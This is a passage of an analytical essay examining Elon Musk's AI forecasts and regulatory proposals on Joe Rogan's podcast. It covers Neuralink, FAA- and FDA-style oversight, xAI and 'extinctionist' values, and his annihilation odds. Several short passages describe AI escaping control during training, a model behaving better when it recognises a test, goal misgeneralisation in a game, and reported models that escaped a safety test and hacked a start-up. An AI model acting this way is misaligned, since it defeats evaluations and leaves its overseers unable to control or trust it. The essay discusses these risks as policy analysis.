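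In May 2020 Musk described the implant procedure to Rogan. A surgeon would remove a disc of skull about an inch across, a robot would insert fine wires a few millimetres into the brain while avoiding blood vessels, and the device would fill the hole. He thought Neuralink might be able to implant one in a person in less than a year, but it took more than three and a half years. Vance's *The Merge* dates the first operation to 28 January 2024. The patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, and the procedure closely followed Musk's description.

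He made a bolder forecast when Rogan asked how long it would be before people no longer had to talk. Musk said five years in the best case, "but 10 years is more like it". The five-year date passed in May 2025, and the ten-year date is May 2030. Neuralink's results so far fall far short of what he described.

The closest result comes from its speech trial. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, reports that one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, reached 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 6 bits per second, a little under half the rate of comfortable narration. The user has to try to speak, and the software turns the attempt into words. The implant therefore bypasses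 the mouth but still relies on language, whereas Musk had told Rogan that people would be able to skip the words.

These are early numbers from one person. Neuralink has not published a full paper, and it is unclear whether 75 words a minute is an average or a peak, or whether the company chose the test sentences in advance. Neuralink is also not clearly ahead of university teams. As 江流川 notes, a group at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023, and a participant at the University of California, Davis has used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, adds that the Davis participant works full time using the implant.

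Neuralink's cursor results are more relevant to the argument about bandwidth. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга* that a participant controlled a cursor by thought at a record 11.32 bits per second. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, describes the cursor as faster than that of healthy people. That is plausible, since *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse, but the task was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

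This is a remarkable result for someone who cannot move their hands, but it is only about a ninth of the rate that Musk credited to thumbs, even though the implant bypasses the hand. It is also what Zheng and Meister would have predicted, because it falls within the 10 to 12 bits per second they list for the best human performance in movement tasks. One record cannot prove that there is a ceiling, and a later participant may go well past this one.

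Musk told Rogan that the implant could in principle restore sight and let a quadriplegic person walk. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists its device-control and speech trials as active and its vision trial as upcoming. In November 2026 the company said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then, and that the implant remains investigational and does not restore movement. Neuralink calls its cursor device "Telepathy", but the device detects intended commands such as a click. Most of the evidence for it comes from the company itself, according to *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*.

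Musk's more cautious remarks from 2020 have held up better. He said the first versions would only treat brain injuries, regulatory approval would take time, and real symbiosis with AI might not come until about version ten. When Rogan asked about the next 20 or 25 years, Musk guessed that by then an interface might connect almost all of a person's neurons to an AI.

That 2020 guess puts the full interface at about 2045, which is a problem for the plan because merging can keep AI tied to human wishes only if it is ready before people lose control of AI. By the five-year forecast Musk gave *The Economist* in July 2026, the interface would arrive about 14 years too late.

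### "Mind viruses" in 2020

Musk also talked in this episode about a "mind virus", a phrase that became important to his later warnings about AI. He told Rogan that countries were no longer isolated enough from each other, so a mind virus could infect too much of the world, and people needed some kind of immunity. Rogan assumed he meant malicious software getting into a brain implant, but Musk said he meant a wrongheaded idea that spreads from person to person. Rogan compared this to cult thinking.

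The biologist Richard Dawkins had already written about religion as a virus of the mind in the early 1990s. When Musk later began to warn of a "woke mind virus", he tied the idea to a political movement and suggested that an AI could catch such a virus, but he had done neither in this exchange.

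## February 2021: the case for a federal AI regulator

In 2018 Musk told Rogan that his efforts to get AI regulated were futile. In episode 1609, released on 11 February 2021, he argued for regulation again in more detail. Rogan said AI worried him, and Musk replied that it should be overseen by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the exchange at length. The article is a single unofficial record, so its wording is less certain than that of the 2018 quotations.

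### The referee and Rogan's two doubts

Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. Musk didn't defend the government's competence, but said he wanted it to do as little as possible and that its proper role was to be "the referee on the field". He saw a problem when the referee starts playing, or when there are more referees than players, as he said there were in California. He argued that people still prefer an annoying referee to none.

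Musk also thought a government agency was less likely than an industry-run body to suffer regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, though it might happen to either. He said "the inmates are running the asylum" unless somebody can tell "Facebook, or Google or Tesla" what is and isn't acceptable, or at least tell the public what it has found.

This is a reason to prefer one kind of regulator to another, but it doesn't show that either would work well. An agency can be fully independent of the companies and still not understand what they are building. The insight committee Musk proposed in 2018 was a better answer to Rogan's doubt, because its first job would have been to learn about AI.

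Rogan also worried that any agency would come too late, after machines had become sentient and begun to judge whether humans were a threat or were needed at all. Musk replied that an agency was no "panacea" and that "some significant risk" would remain, but that the good outweighed the bad. That modest claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't address timing. Musk added that it "took a while" before the United States had an FAA or an FDA, which if anything supports Rogan.

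### What had changed since 2018

The agency Musk proposed in 2021 could forbid things, whereas the committee he proposed in 2018 would only have advised. His fallback was that the agency should "at least report back to the public", which is close to the committee's role. He still didn't say what the agency should measure.

Musk had made the stronger version of the case before, though it was new to Rogan's listeners. He had asked the governors for an agency in 2017. In November 2019 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a government agency should confirm that AI posed no risk to public safety, and complained that too little money was going into AI safety. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* shows that he was already using the referee comparison then. *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) reports that he was still using it in November 2023.

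Musk could also have used the capture argument in 2018 to answer Rogan's suggestion that the companies simply agree among themselves. By 2021, he included his own company among those that needed a regulator.

The FAA was an odd model for Musk to choose, because he was in a dispute with it. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a Starship prototype after the FAA had refused to waive its limit on risk to the public. On 28 January 2021, two weeks before the episode, Musk wrote on Twitter that the FAA's space division had a "fundamentally broken regulatory structure", though he thought its aircraft division was fine. That he still held the agency up as a model is some evidence of his sincerity, but the division he criticised was the one that regulated SpaceX.

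### Aircraft, drugs and seat belts

Musk told Rogan that before these agencies existed, a company close to bankruptcy would cut corners and somebody would die. The history supports his point about the delay, but desperate companies played a smaller part than he suggested.

Federal regulation of aviation began in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, when Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft. Aviation industry leaders had asked for this because they thought the public would not fly in large numbers until flying was safer. The FAA dates from 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The main failing was in the government's air traffic control system, which left much of the sky unmonitored.

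The drug example fits Musk's account better. A 1906 law banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines but did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. A reform bill that had been before Congress since 1933 passed in 1938 and required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But Massengill was an established firm meeting a demand for a liquid medicine, and it skipped a test that no law required.

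The best evidence for Musk's case is the later thalidomide episode, which he didn't mention. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative until its maker supplied better safety data. The agency already had the power to refuse approval, so it could act before the harm occurred. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with severe defects, but very few in the United States.

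Musk told Rogan in 2021 that carmakers had fought seat belts "for decades", then said ten to twenty years. In 2018, according to The Singju Post, he had said more than a decade. The lower figures are about right. Ford offered belts as an option in 1956, American manufacturers were fitting them in front seats as standard by 1964, and a federal rule required them in new cars from 1968. Musk also said the data was absolutely clear throughout. Crash researchers had good laboratory evidence in the 1950s, but Volvo's study of 28,000 accidents, which settled the matter for many people, came out only in 1967.

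The delay certainly led to deaths, as Musk said, but carmakers were not the only cause. In the early 1980s, long after cars were required to have seat belts, only about one American in eight wore one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, estimates that wearing a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 per cent. If only one person in eight wears a belt, total deaths fall by less than 6 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent if nine in ten do. Most of the benefit therefore came only after states passed laws requiring people to wear belts, starting with New York in 1984. NHTSA credits belts with saving about 330,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012.

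Musk's story of long industry resistance fits airbags much better. Federal regulators first proposed requiring this kind of automatic protection in 1969, but carmakers fought the idea through the 1970s and 1980s, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the 1998 model year. Musk told Rogan that airbags were "crazy good" and suggested that modern ones might have made belts unnecessary. This is bad advice, because NHTSA has estimated the benefit of an airbag without a belt at around 14 per cent, less than a third of the benefit of a belt alone.

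Musk also said that an unbelted child sitting badly in the front seat would probably be fine, because Tesla's airbags adjust to the occupant. Early airbags killed more than 100 American children. The regulator's rule was partly to blame, because it required bags forceful enough to protect an unbelted adult man. That history supports Musk's earlier advice to understand a technology before making rules for it.

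### The evidence on capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. Each company in an industry has far more at stake in how the government regulates it than each member of the public does, so the companies try harder to influence the regulator. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later scholars have found this too sweeping. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people often allege capture on thin evidence, that capture varies in degree, and that good regulatory design can reduce it.

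Carmakers who opposed airbags appealed to the regulator's superior, President Nixon. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, who ran Ford, complained to him about safety rules in a meeting that his taping system recorded. His administration then postponed the airbag requirement. Companies could put the same kind of pressure on an AI agency that answered to a president.

The FAA had also just had its worst failure in decades. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had misled the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. In January 2021, five weeks before Musk held up the FAA as a model, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the deception. The episode makes the FAA an embarrassing example for Musk,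 but it also partly supports his comparison, because the agency was weakest where it had let the industry check itself.

Evidence on industry bodies also mostly supports Musk's case. After a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care to improve their safety and environmental performance. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were cutting their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let poor performers benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

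The main counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from rival companies, inspect the operators' plants, and most observers think the institute has improved safety. But a government regulator that can shut plants backs up the institute, and every operator knows that one bad accident could ruin them all. Musk moved closer to this model in 2026, when, according to Fortune, he proposed that rival AI labs review each other's models, with the government as a last resort.

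His claim that government bodies are less prone to capture is therefore probably right in general. AI poses a further difficulty because governments, which he said must not be players, buy AI for their armed forces and want their own country's companies to win. Congress has had to separate such roles before. It split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash in Florida, it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties.

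### Whether an FAA or FDA for AI would work

Before the FAA certifies a large airliner, engineers must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. They can attempt this because they know what each part is for and can estimate how often it fails. Nobody can do the same for a large AI model, which its developers train on huge amounts of data and then test to find out what it can do.

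Such tests can easily miss an ability. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to a language model that OpenAI was already selling, and it got 18 per cent right. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model got 79 per cent right. A regulator that had certified the model on the first result would have badly underestimated its ability.

The FDA is a closer match, because pharmacologists often can't predict what a drug will do either. The agency also oversees drugs during development. A company needs its permission before giving a new drug to people, and then tests the drug on small groups before larger ones. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to show that its model was safe enough at one stage of training or use before going on to the next. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed something similar for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a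 British research body, in *Safe before sale* (2023).

Staged approval would matter a great deal for the danger Musk described in 2018. An AI might escape control while its developers were still training or testing it, and a certificate issued at the point of sale would then come too late. But tests may be less reliable for AI than for drugs, because a capable AI might recognise a test and behave better during it. A company can also withdraw a drug, and a regulator can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have copied its public files.

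Musk's own industry is regulated under a looser system than either of the two he used as models. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software could behave dangerously at junctions, and fixed the fault with a software update. This approach can work for software whose faults appear only in use, as long as each fault harms few people, but Musk did not expect that to be true of general AI.

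That expectation also weakens his choice of models. Flying became very safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules, and the FDA got its main powers after people had died. An AI agency could similarly learn from small accidents, such as a system that defrauds customers or breaks into a company's network, but those lessons would apply to a large accident only if the small ones resembled it closely enough.

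Musk's Tesla example also shows how little a regulator can achieve without real powers. He told Rogan that Tesla's cars had the lowest probability of injury of any that NHTSA had tested. In October 2018, NHTSA had told Tesla that this claim was misleading, because its crash ratings cannot be used to compare cars of very different weights, and had referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission. Tesla's lawyers disputed the letter, and Musk was still making the claim more than two years later. He then raised much the same objection as NHTSA, telling Rogan that a small car with a high rating would do badly in a collision with a big car with a low one.

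As of mid-2026, the United States still had no AI agency of the kind Musk wanted. Fortune reported that President Trump signed an executive order that June asking AI companies to let the government oversee their unreleased models. Like the FDA's rules, the request applies before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

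## October 2023: xAI and the fear of AI built by "extinctionists"

When Musk returned to Rogan's show on 31 October 2023, he had his own AI company. He had registered xAI in Nevada that March, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and announced it on 12 July. Metz and McBride reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023) that xAI's mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". In *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, Pastis (2023) discussed the announcement alongside Musk's best-known warning from 2014.

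xAI began with a team of 12, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023), the company's adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Six weeks before xAI's launch, the center had published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk's choice of Hendrycks suggests that he still took the danger seriously, though an adviser can't stop a company from releasing a product.

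On 14 July Musk introduced the company in a live audio discussion on Twitter. He said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (2023). *Elon Musk Announces xAI* (2023), a forum post summarizing the event, gives his goal as a "good" AGI.

He also said that, to be safe, the AI should be "maximally truth-seeking, maximally curious", because a curious AI would find humanity interesting and would not want to destroy it. Information Age's *Elon Musk has launched his own AI company* reported that he called such an AI "pro-humanity". The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni replied that models can't be curious because they aren't sentient, according to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023). But a program can seek out surprising information without feeling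 anything, and researchers have built game-playing systems that earn points for doing so. The bigger problem with Musk's argument is that an AI could find humanity interesting without caring about its survival, just as biologists find fruit flies very interesting but kill them in huge numbers.

xAI gave its first model, Grok, to a group of testers on the weekend after the episode. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) quotes Musk's boast that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. When he complained to Rogan about ChatGPT, he was a few days from releasing a competitor to it.

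### What Musk told Rogan

An unofficial transcript, matijagrcic's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk podcast #2054* (2023), needs careful handling because it has no speaker labels and records a livestream in which a YouTuber called Kevin plays the episode, talks over it and skips the parts that bore him. After Musk asks how AI could go wrong, Kevin gives a list that runs from nuclear weapons to anaesthesia. Musk's own answer comes after the list, and Wright (2023), in *Elon Musk: AI could pose existential risk if it becomes 'anti-human'*, confirms the wording of that answer.

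The subject came up when Rogan asked if Musk ever dreamed that he hadn't bought Twitter. Musk said he had worried about the company's "corrosive effect on civilization". He blamed a philosophy that he thought had ruined downtown San Francisco, where Twitter had its headquarters. Such a philosophy would normally have stayed local, he said, but Twitter had spread it around the world as a "mind virus". Rogan said it was almost like a death cult. Musk agreed, saying, "It's essentially the extinctionists." NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter* (2023) identifies the speaker of each remark.

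Musk had used "mind virus" in 2020 to mean any bad idea, but he now meant a particular political outlook, which he thought AI could pick up.

Musk's argument started from extreme environmentalism, which he said leads people to "view humanity as a plague on the surface of the earth". A BBC report, reposted as Class FM's *AI Summit*, quotes him as saying that people who start by thinking humans are bad will naturally conclude that humans should die out. If such people programmed an AI, he said, "its utility function will be the extinction of humanity", and they wouldn't even think that was bad.

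Rogan returned to the idea near the end of the episode and asked what would happen if the mind virus took control of a superintelligence. Musk called this the biggest danger from AI. He didn't think anyone could openly program such values into an AI, but he thought it could happen implicitly because so many AI companies are in or near San Francisco. An AI might then conclude that the world would be better with no people and "engineer that outcome". The Chinook Observer pointed out that he did not explain how.

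The first step of the argument is the weakest. Someone can believe that people do great damage to nature and conclude that they should do less of it, as most environmentalists do. Musk is hardly hostile to their aims. He sells electric cars and solar panels, and in the same conversation he said that a 100-mile by 100-mile square of solar panels could power the United States.

His claim that values can enter an AI implicitly is much stronger. Developers train a chatbot such as ChatGPT to predict huge amounts of text, then pay people to compare its answers, and adjust it towards the answers those people prefer. Values can come from the text, the company's instructions to the raters or the raters' own tastes, without anyone deliberately choosing them. But geography matters less than Musk suggested. In a 2022 paper on the method, OpenAI described a team of about 40 contractors, most of them English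 speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. xAI also recruited its engineers to work in the Bay Area, so an argument from location would count against Musk's company too.

As evidence that this was already happening, Musk said that ChatGPT was "pretty woke" and would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. A political slant in a chatbot shows that training can instil preferences its users never asked for. But such a slant is far less extreme than wanting everyone dead, and Musk offered no evidence or argument linking the two.

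Musk was also more hopeful than in 2018, when he told Rogan that the outcome could be terrible or great. He now thought a good outcome was the most likely, though not certain, provided developers made sure their AI was not "accidentally anti-human".

### Les Knight and the "extinctionists"

Musk gave Rogan one example, a man on the front page of the *New York Times* who led an "extinctionist" movement. He didn't name the man, who was Les Knight, then 75, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. The climate reporter Cara Buckley profiled Knight in November 2022, shortly after the world's population reached eight billion, and Fox News attacked the article as "glowing".

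Musk said Knight "literally says" that there are eight billion people in the world and it would be better if there were none. This closely matches the article's headline, which Jordan News kept when it reprinted the piece as *Earth now has 8 billion humans. This man wishes there were none* (2022). Musk may well have been quoting the newspaper's summary of Knight's view rather than Knight. Knight does think the Earth would be better off without people, so the summary is fair on that point.

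Musk left out Knight's method, which is to ask people to stop having children so that the species dies out over a century or so without anyone being harmed. Buckley said he put "voluntary" in the name to show that he opposes mass murder and forced birth control. The movement's newsletter *These Exit Times* (1991) includes a half-joking scale of environmental opinion that separates "phasing out" the human species from exterminating it painlessly, and ends with wishing a horrible disease from outer space on everyone.

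Knight doesn't claim to speak for environmentalists. In an interview with Saracino (2019) in *To breed or not to breed. Making kin toward climate justice*, he said that the modern environmental movement tries to change people's behaviour, which he considers necessary but insufficient. Buckley described Knight's group as more a loose consortium than a movement, and wrote that hardly anyone else goes as far in public. Daily Kos (2023), a left-wing site that dislikes Musk, rightly complained that he had attributed one man's unpopular idea to a whole movement.

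Musk also told Rogan that Knight's philosophy was "prevalent in San Francisco", but he gave no evidence that anyone there, let alone any AI developer, wants humanity to end. Many people in San Francisco may decide against having children because of the climate, but that is a choice about their own families. Knight himself lives in Portland, Oregon, according to Willamette Week's *Portland Man Atop Voluntary Human Extinction Group Explains His Philosophy* (2022).

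He had better examples from the AI industry. He has often said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. In July 2023 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it. Neither man is an environmentalist or wants anyone killed. But a developer who thinks it acceptable for machines to replace humanity might take fewer precautions against that outcome, and people with that view have had real influence over the technology.

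Aum Shinrikyo in Japan is the obvious example of a true death cult with technical skills. Its chemists made the nerve gas sarin, which members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A group like that would be dangerous if it obtained a powerful AI, but it would be using the AI as a weapon and would not need the AI to share its beliefs.

### Bad values and loss of control

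In 2018, Musk warned that AI would escape human control no matter who built it. In his reply to Pinker that year, he worried that a general AI's utility function would be open-ended. By 2023, he was worried about what the function would contain, and therefore about who was writing it.

These are different problems. Getting an AI to do what its developers intend is mostly a technical matter. Deciding what they ought to intend is a moral and political one. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, drew this distinction in a 2020 paper on AI and values, and it gives four possible cases:

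| | The AI pursues the goal its makers intended | The AI pursues some other goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Makers want people to flourish** | The outcome nearly everyone hopes for | Musk's main fear in 2018, and Bostrom's |
| **Makers want people gone** | Musk's main fear in 2023 | Unpredictable: the AI might ignore its makers' wish and still be dangerous |

Wanting humanity to thrive doesn't solve the technical problem of getting an AI to learn the intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale in 2022 with a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end, and the AI learned to reach it almost every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin. Nobody on the team wanted this,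 and they couldn't see it in the training scores. A well-intentioned team could make the same kind of mistake with a far more capable system.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the makers have decent values and a 50 per cent chance that the AI does what they intend. If things go well only when both are true, and the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is 45 per cent (0.9 × 0.5). Removing every extinctionist from the industry would raise that only to 50 per cent, while improving the technical odds to 90 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent. The priorities would be reversed if the technical odds were already excellent and decent values were rare, but Musk gave Rogan no reason to think this was the case in 2023.

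Solving the technical problem would make the question of values more urgent, because an extinctionist with a perfectly obedient superintelligence is more dangerous than one whose machine behaves erratically. This is the best case for Musk's newer warning, and it doesn't depend on Knight, since it applies equally to a dictator or a company that wants power for itself. The British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire, where officials discussed misuse and loss of control separately. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists misuse as the subject of the first discussion.

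Musk's own scenario doesn't fit neatly into either category. An AI that held Knight's values would promote contraception and wait for humanity to die out. It would kill people only if it kept his aim but dropped his insistence on consent, which would be a case of an AI pursuing a badly specified goal, as in *Superintelligence*. The word "accidentally" also suggests this reading, since an accidentally anti-human AI is one whose makers failed to give it the goal they intended. Replacing them with people who like humanity more would not prevent this kind of failure.

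Near the end of the episode, Rogan raised the older worry of an AI that could make its own decisions, build a better version of itself and see humans as nothing but a problem. Musk agreed that this was a risk, then moved straight on to the politics of ChatGPT.

Musk still worried about control. He also compared AI with a genie let out of a bottle, as Rogan had in 2018, and said it might be more dangerous than a nuclear bomb. Two days later, in a public conversation in London with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, he said that people should be "quite concerned" about having an off switch, and wondered what would happen if AIs received a software update and stopped being friendly (*AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, The Irish Times, 2023). People would want an off switch to guard against losing control whatever values the developers had, so the change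 on Rogan's show was one of emphasis.

The change was still important because Musk had just founded an AI company. xAI would be as dangerous as OpenAI if nobody could control AI, but a company with the right values looks like part of the solution if the danger comes from developers with the wrong ones.

### The criticism that week

Press reports set Musk's remarks beside sceptical comments from Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg told BBC Radio 4 that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" should not crowd out more immediate challenges. He was talking about the summit in general, not answering Musk. The Independent reported that the immediate challenge he stressed was generative AI in the 2024 British and American elections. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023)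 reports that he also compared fears about AI to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle.

The comparison with bicycles is a weak argument, since some past fears about technology, such as those about leaded petrol, were justified. Clegg's point about crowding out is more serious, because governments have limited time and staff. His employer, Meta, also had an interest in the matter, because it was releasing powerful models for others to download, and rules aimed at extreme risks might have stopped those releases.

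Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, called the doomsday scenario "kind of sci-fi" and wanted policy work on nearer-term problems, such as keeping AI from prescribing drugs before it was ready. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, recounts that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed to limits on energy and water. Such limits may slow AI down, but it could still become dangerous.

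Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, went further than any of them. "There's no science in X risk," he said, meaning existential risk. He thought some people sincerely believed in the danger and others used it as a ploy, and he wanted governments to deal with concrete harms such as discrimination by algorithms. The Chinook Observer included these comments in its article on the episode, but he had made them in September, so they weren't a response to Musk either.

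Venkatasubramanian was right that estimates of the risk rest largely on argument and judgement, because no well-tested theory predicts what a superintelligent AI would do. Musk could fairly answer that nobody can collect statistics on an event that has never happened, and that this doesn't make the event unlikely. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody would have wanted them to wait for data. Unlike people estimating the risk from AI, though, they could base their calculations on well-tested physics.

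Musk could have answered the objection about crowding out as Max Tegmark did. Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that people worried about existential risk need to support those who warn about immediate harms, as allies in getting safety standards in place. Events that week partly supported his view, since both concerns made progress. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that dealt mostly with present problems, and two days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm.

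Neither reply supports the story about extinctionists, because both defend taking extreme risks seriously in general. The best support for that story comes from the research on present harms that Venkatasubramanian wanted governments to act on. If a hiring program trained on past decisions learns to reject women, it has absorbed a value that its makers never chose, which is what Musk feared would happen in San Francisco. Musk and Venkatasubramanian disagreed about which values AI was absorbing and how much damage those values could do.

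## November 2024 and February 2025: the odds of annihilation and the dates for superhuman AI

Musk gave Rogan figures in the November 2024 and February 2025 episodes, nearly all of them in the second. In 2018 he had not said when AI would escape human control, and in 2023 he had called a good outcome the most likely one without saying how likely.

### The election-eve episode

Episode 2223, released on 4 November 2024, lasted about three hours, and Musk and Rogan spent most of it on the next day's election, illegal immigration and censorship. *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024) is a partial transcript with gaps and unreliable speaker labels. In it, the main exchange on AI lasts about eight minutes and begins an hour and three-quarters in, when Rogan asks about plans for Grok. Musk called Grok very similar to ChatGPT but without "the woke parameters",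 and said it was supposed to do anything legal a user asked. The two men then spent most of the exchange trying to make Grok write vulgar jokes about transgender swimmers. The jokes were tamer than they wanted, and both agreed that Grok needed work.

Musk mentioned the odds only in passing. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223 (2024)*, a summary based on a complete transcript, paraphrases him as giving a good outcome a chance of roughly 80 per cent, maybe 90. No second account confirms this, but it fits his estimate in Riyadh the week before of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad", which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (2024). He also wondered how people would find meaning in life alongside AI and robots. Neither account of the episode gives a date for superhuman AI.

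### Eighty per cent good, twenty per cent annihilation

Musk was much more forthcoming on 28 February 2025, in episode 2281. He said he had always thought AI would be far smarter than humans and an existential risk, "and that's turning out to be true". He expected the result to be "either super awesome or super bad". He put the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent and added, "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation."

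He also expected AI to surpass the smartest person "by maybe next year or a couple years", and thought it would probably surpass all of humanity combined in 2029 or 2030. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* takes these quotations from The Singju Post's transcript. Deccan Herald confirms both probabilities and both dates, though it does not quote the word "only". It also reports that Musk told Rogan in the opening minutes that AI-powered sex robots were probably less than five years away.

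The two probabilities, 80 and 20 per cent, add up to 100, so they exclude a merely disappointing future or a disaster that most people survive. Yet in the same episode Musk worried about an all-powerful "woke nanny AI", which would make people miserable but leave them alive. It is unclear which probability he would count that outcome under.

### What the 20 per cent can mean

Musk's figure for the chance of annihilation is a degree of belief. He did not offer Rogan a model or a calculation, and there is no record of superhuman AI from which to estimate the risk. NASA had such a record for the space shuttle. It lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so someone could cite that evidence to put the risk of another flight at about 1.5 per cent. If Musk means his figure literally, he thinks annihilation is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five balls.

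Degrees of belief can still be useful. When a good weather forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about one in five of those days, and anyone can check whether it does. Nobody can check Musk's number that way, because humanity can die out only once. If AI turns out well, he won't have been proved wrong, since he gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance.

The history of the figure suggests that it is very rough. In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10 or 20 per cent or something like that". He gave the same range in Riyadh that October and told Rogan 20 per cent in February 2025. In March 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz that killer robots were 20 per cent likely to annihilate humanity, then halved the figure to "maybe 10 per cent" in the same sentence.

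The figure has also hardly moved. In an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes supplied the same range and Musk replied that the risk was "not zero". IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) reported this as Musk maintaining the range. He gave the interview a day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped control during a safety test and hacked a start-up, according to Oslobođenje's *Uživajte u vožnji* (2026). By then he had seen more than two years of new evidence about how AI systems behave, some of it reassuring and some alarming. The reassuring and alarming evidence might have cancelled out, but an estimate based on evidence would more likely have changed a little.

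Musk did not give Rogan a time frame either, and a 20 per cent risk is much lower per year over a century than over a decade. When Cruz asked him for one, he said five to ten years. Spread evenly, a 20 per cent risk is about 2.2 per cent a year over ten years and 4.4 per cent a year over five. An average American's chance of dying from any cause in a given year is a little under 1 per cent, so on Musk's figures AI is at least twice as dangerous to Americans as all other causes of death combined.

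### How other people's estimates compare

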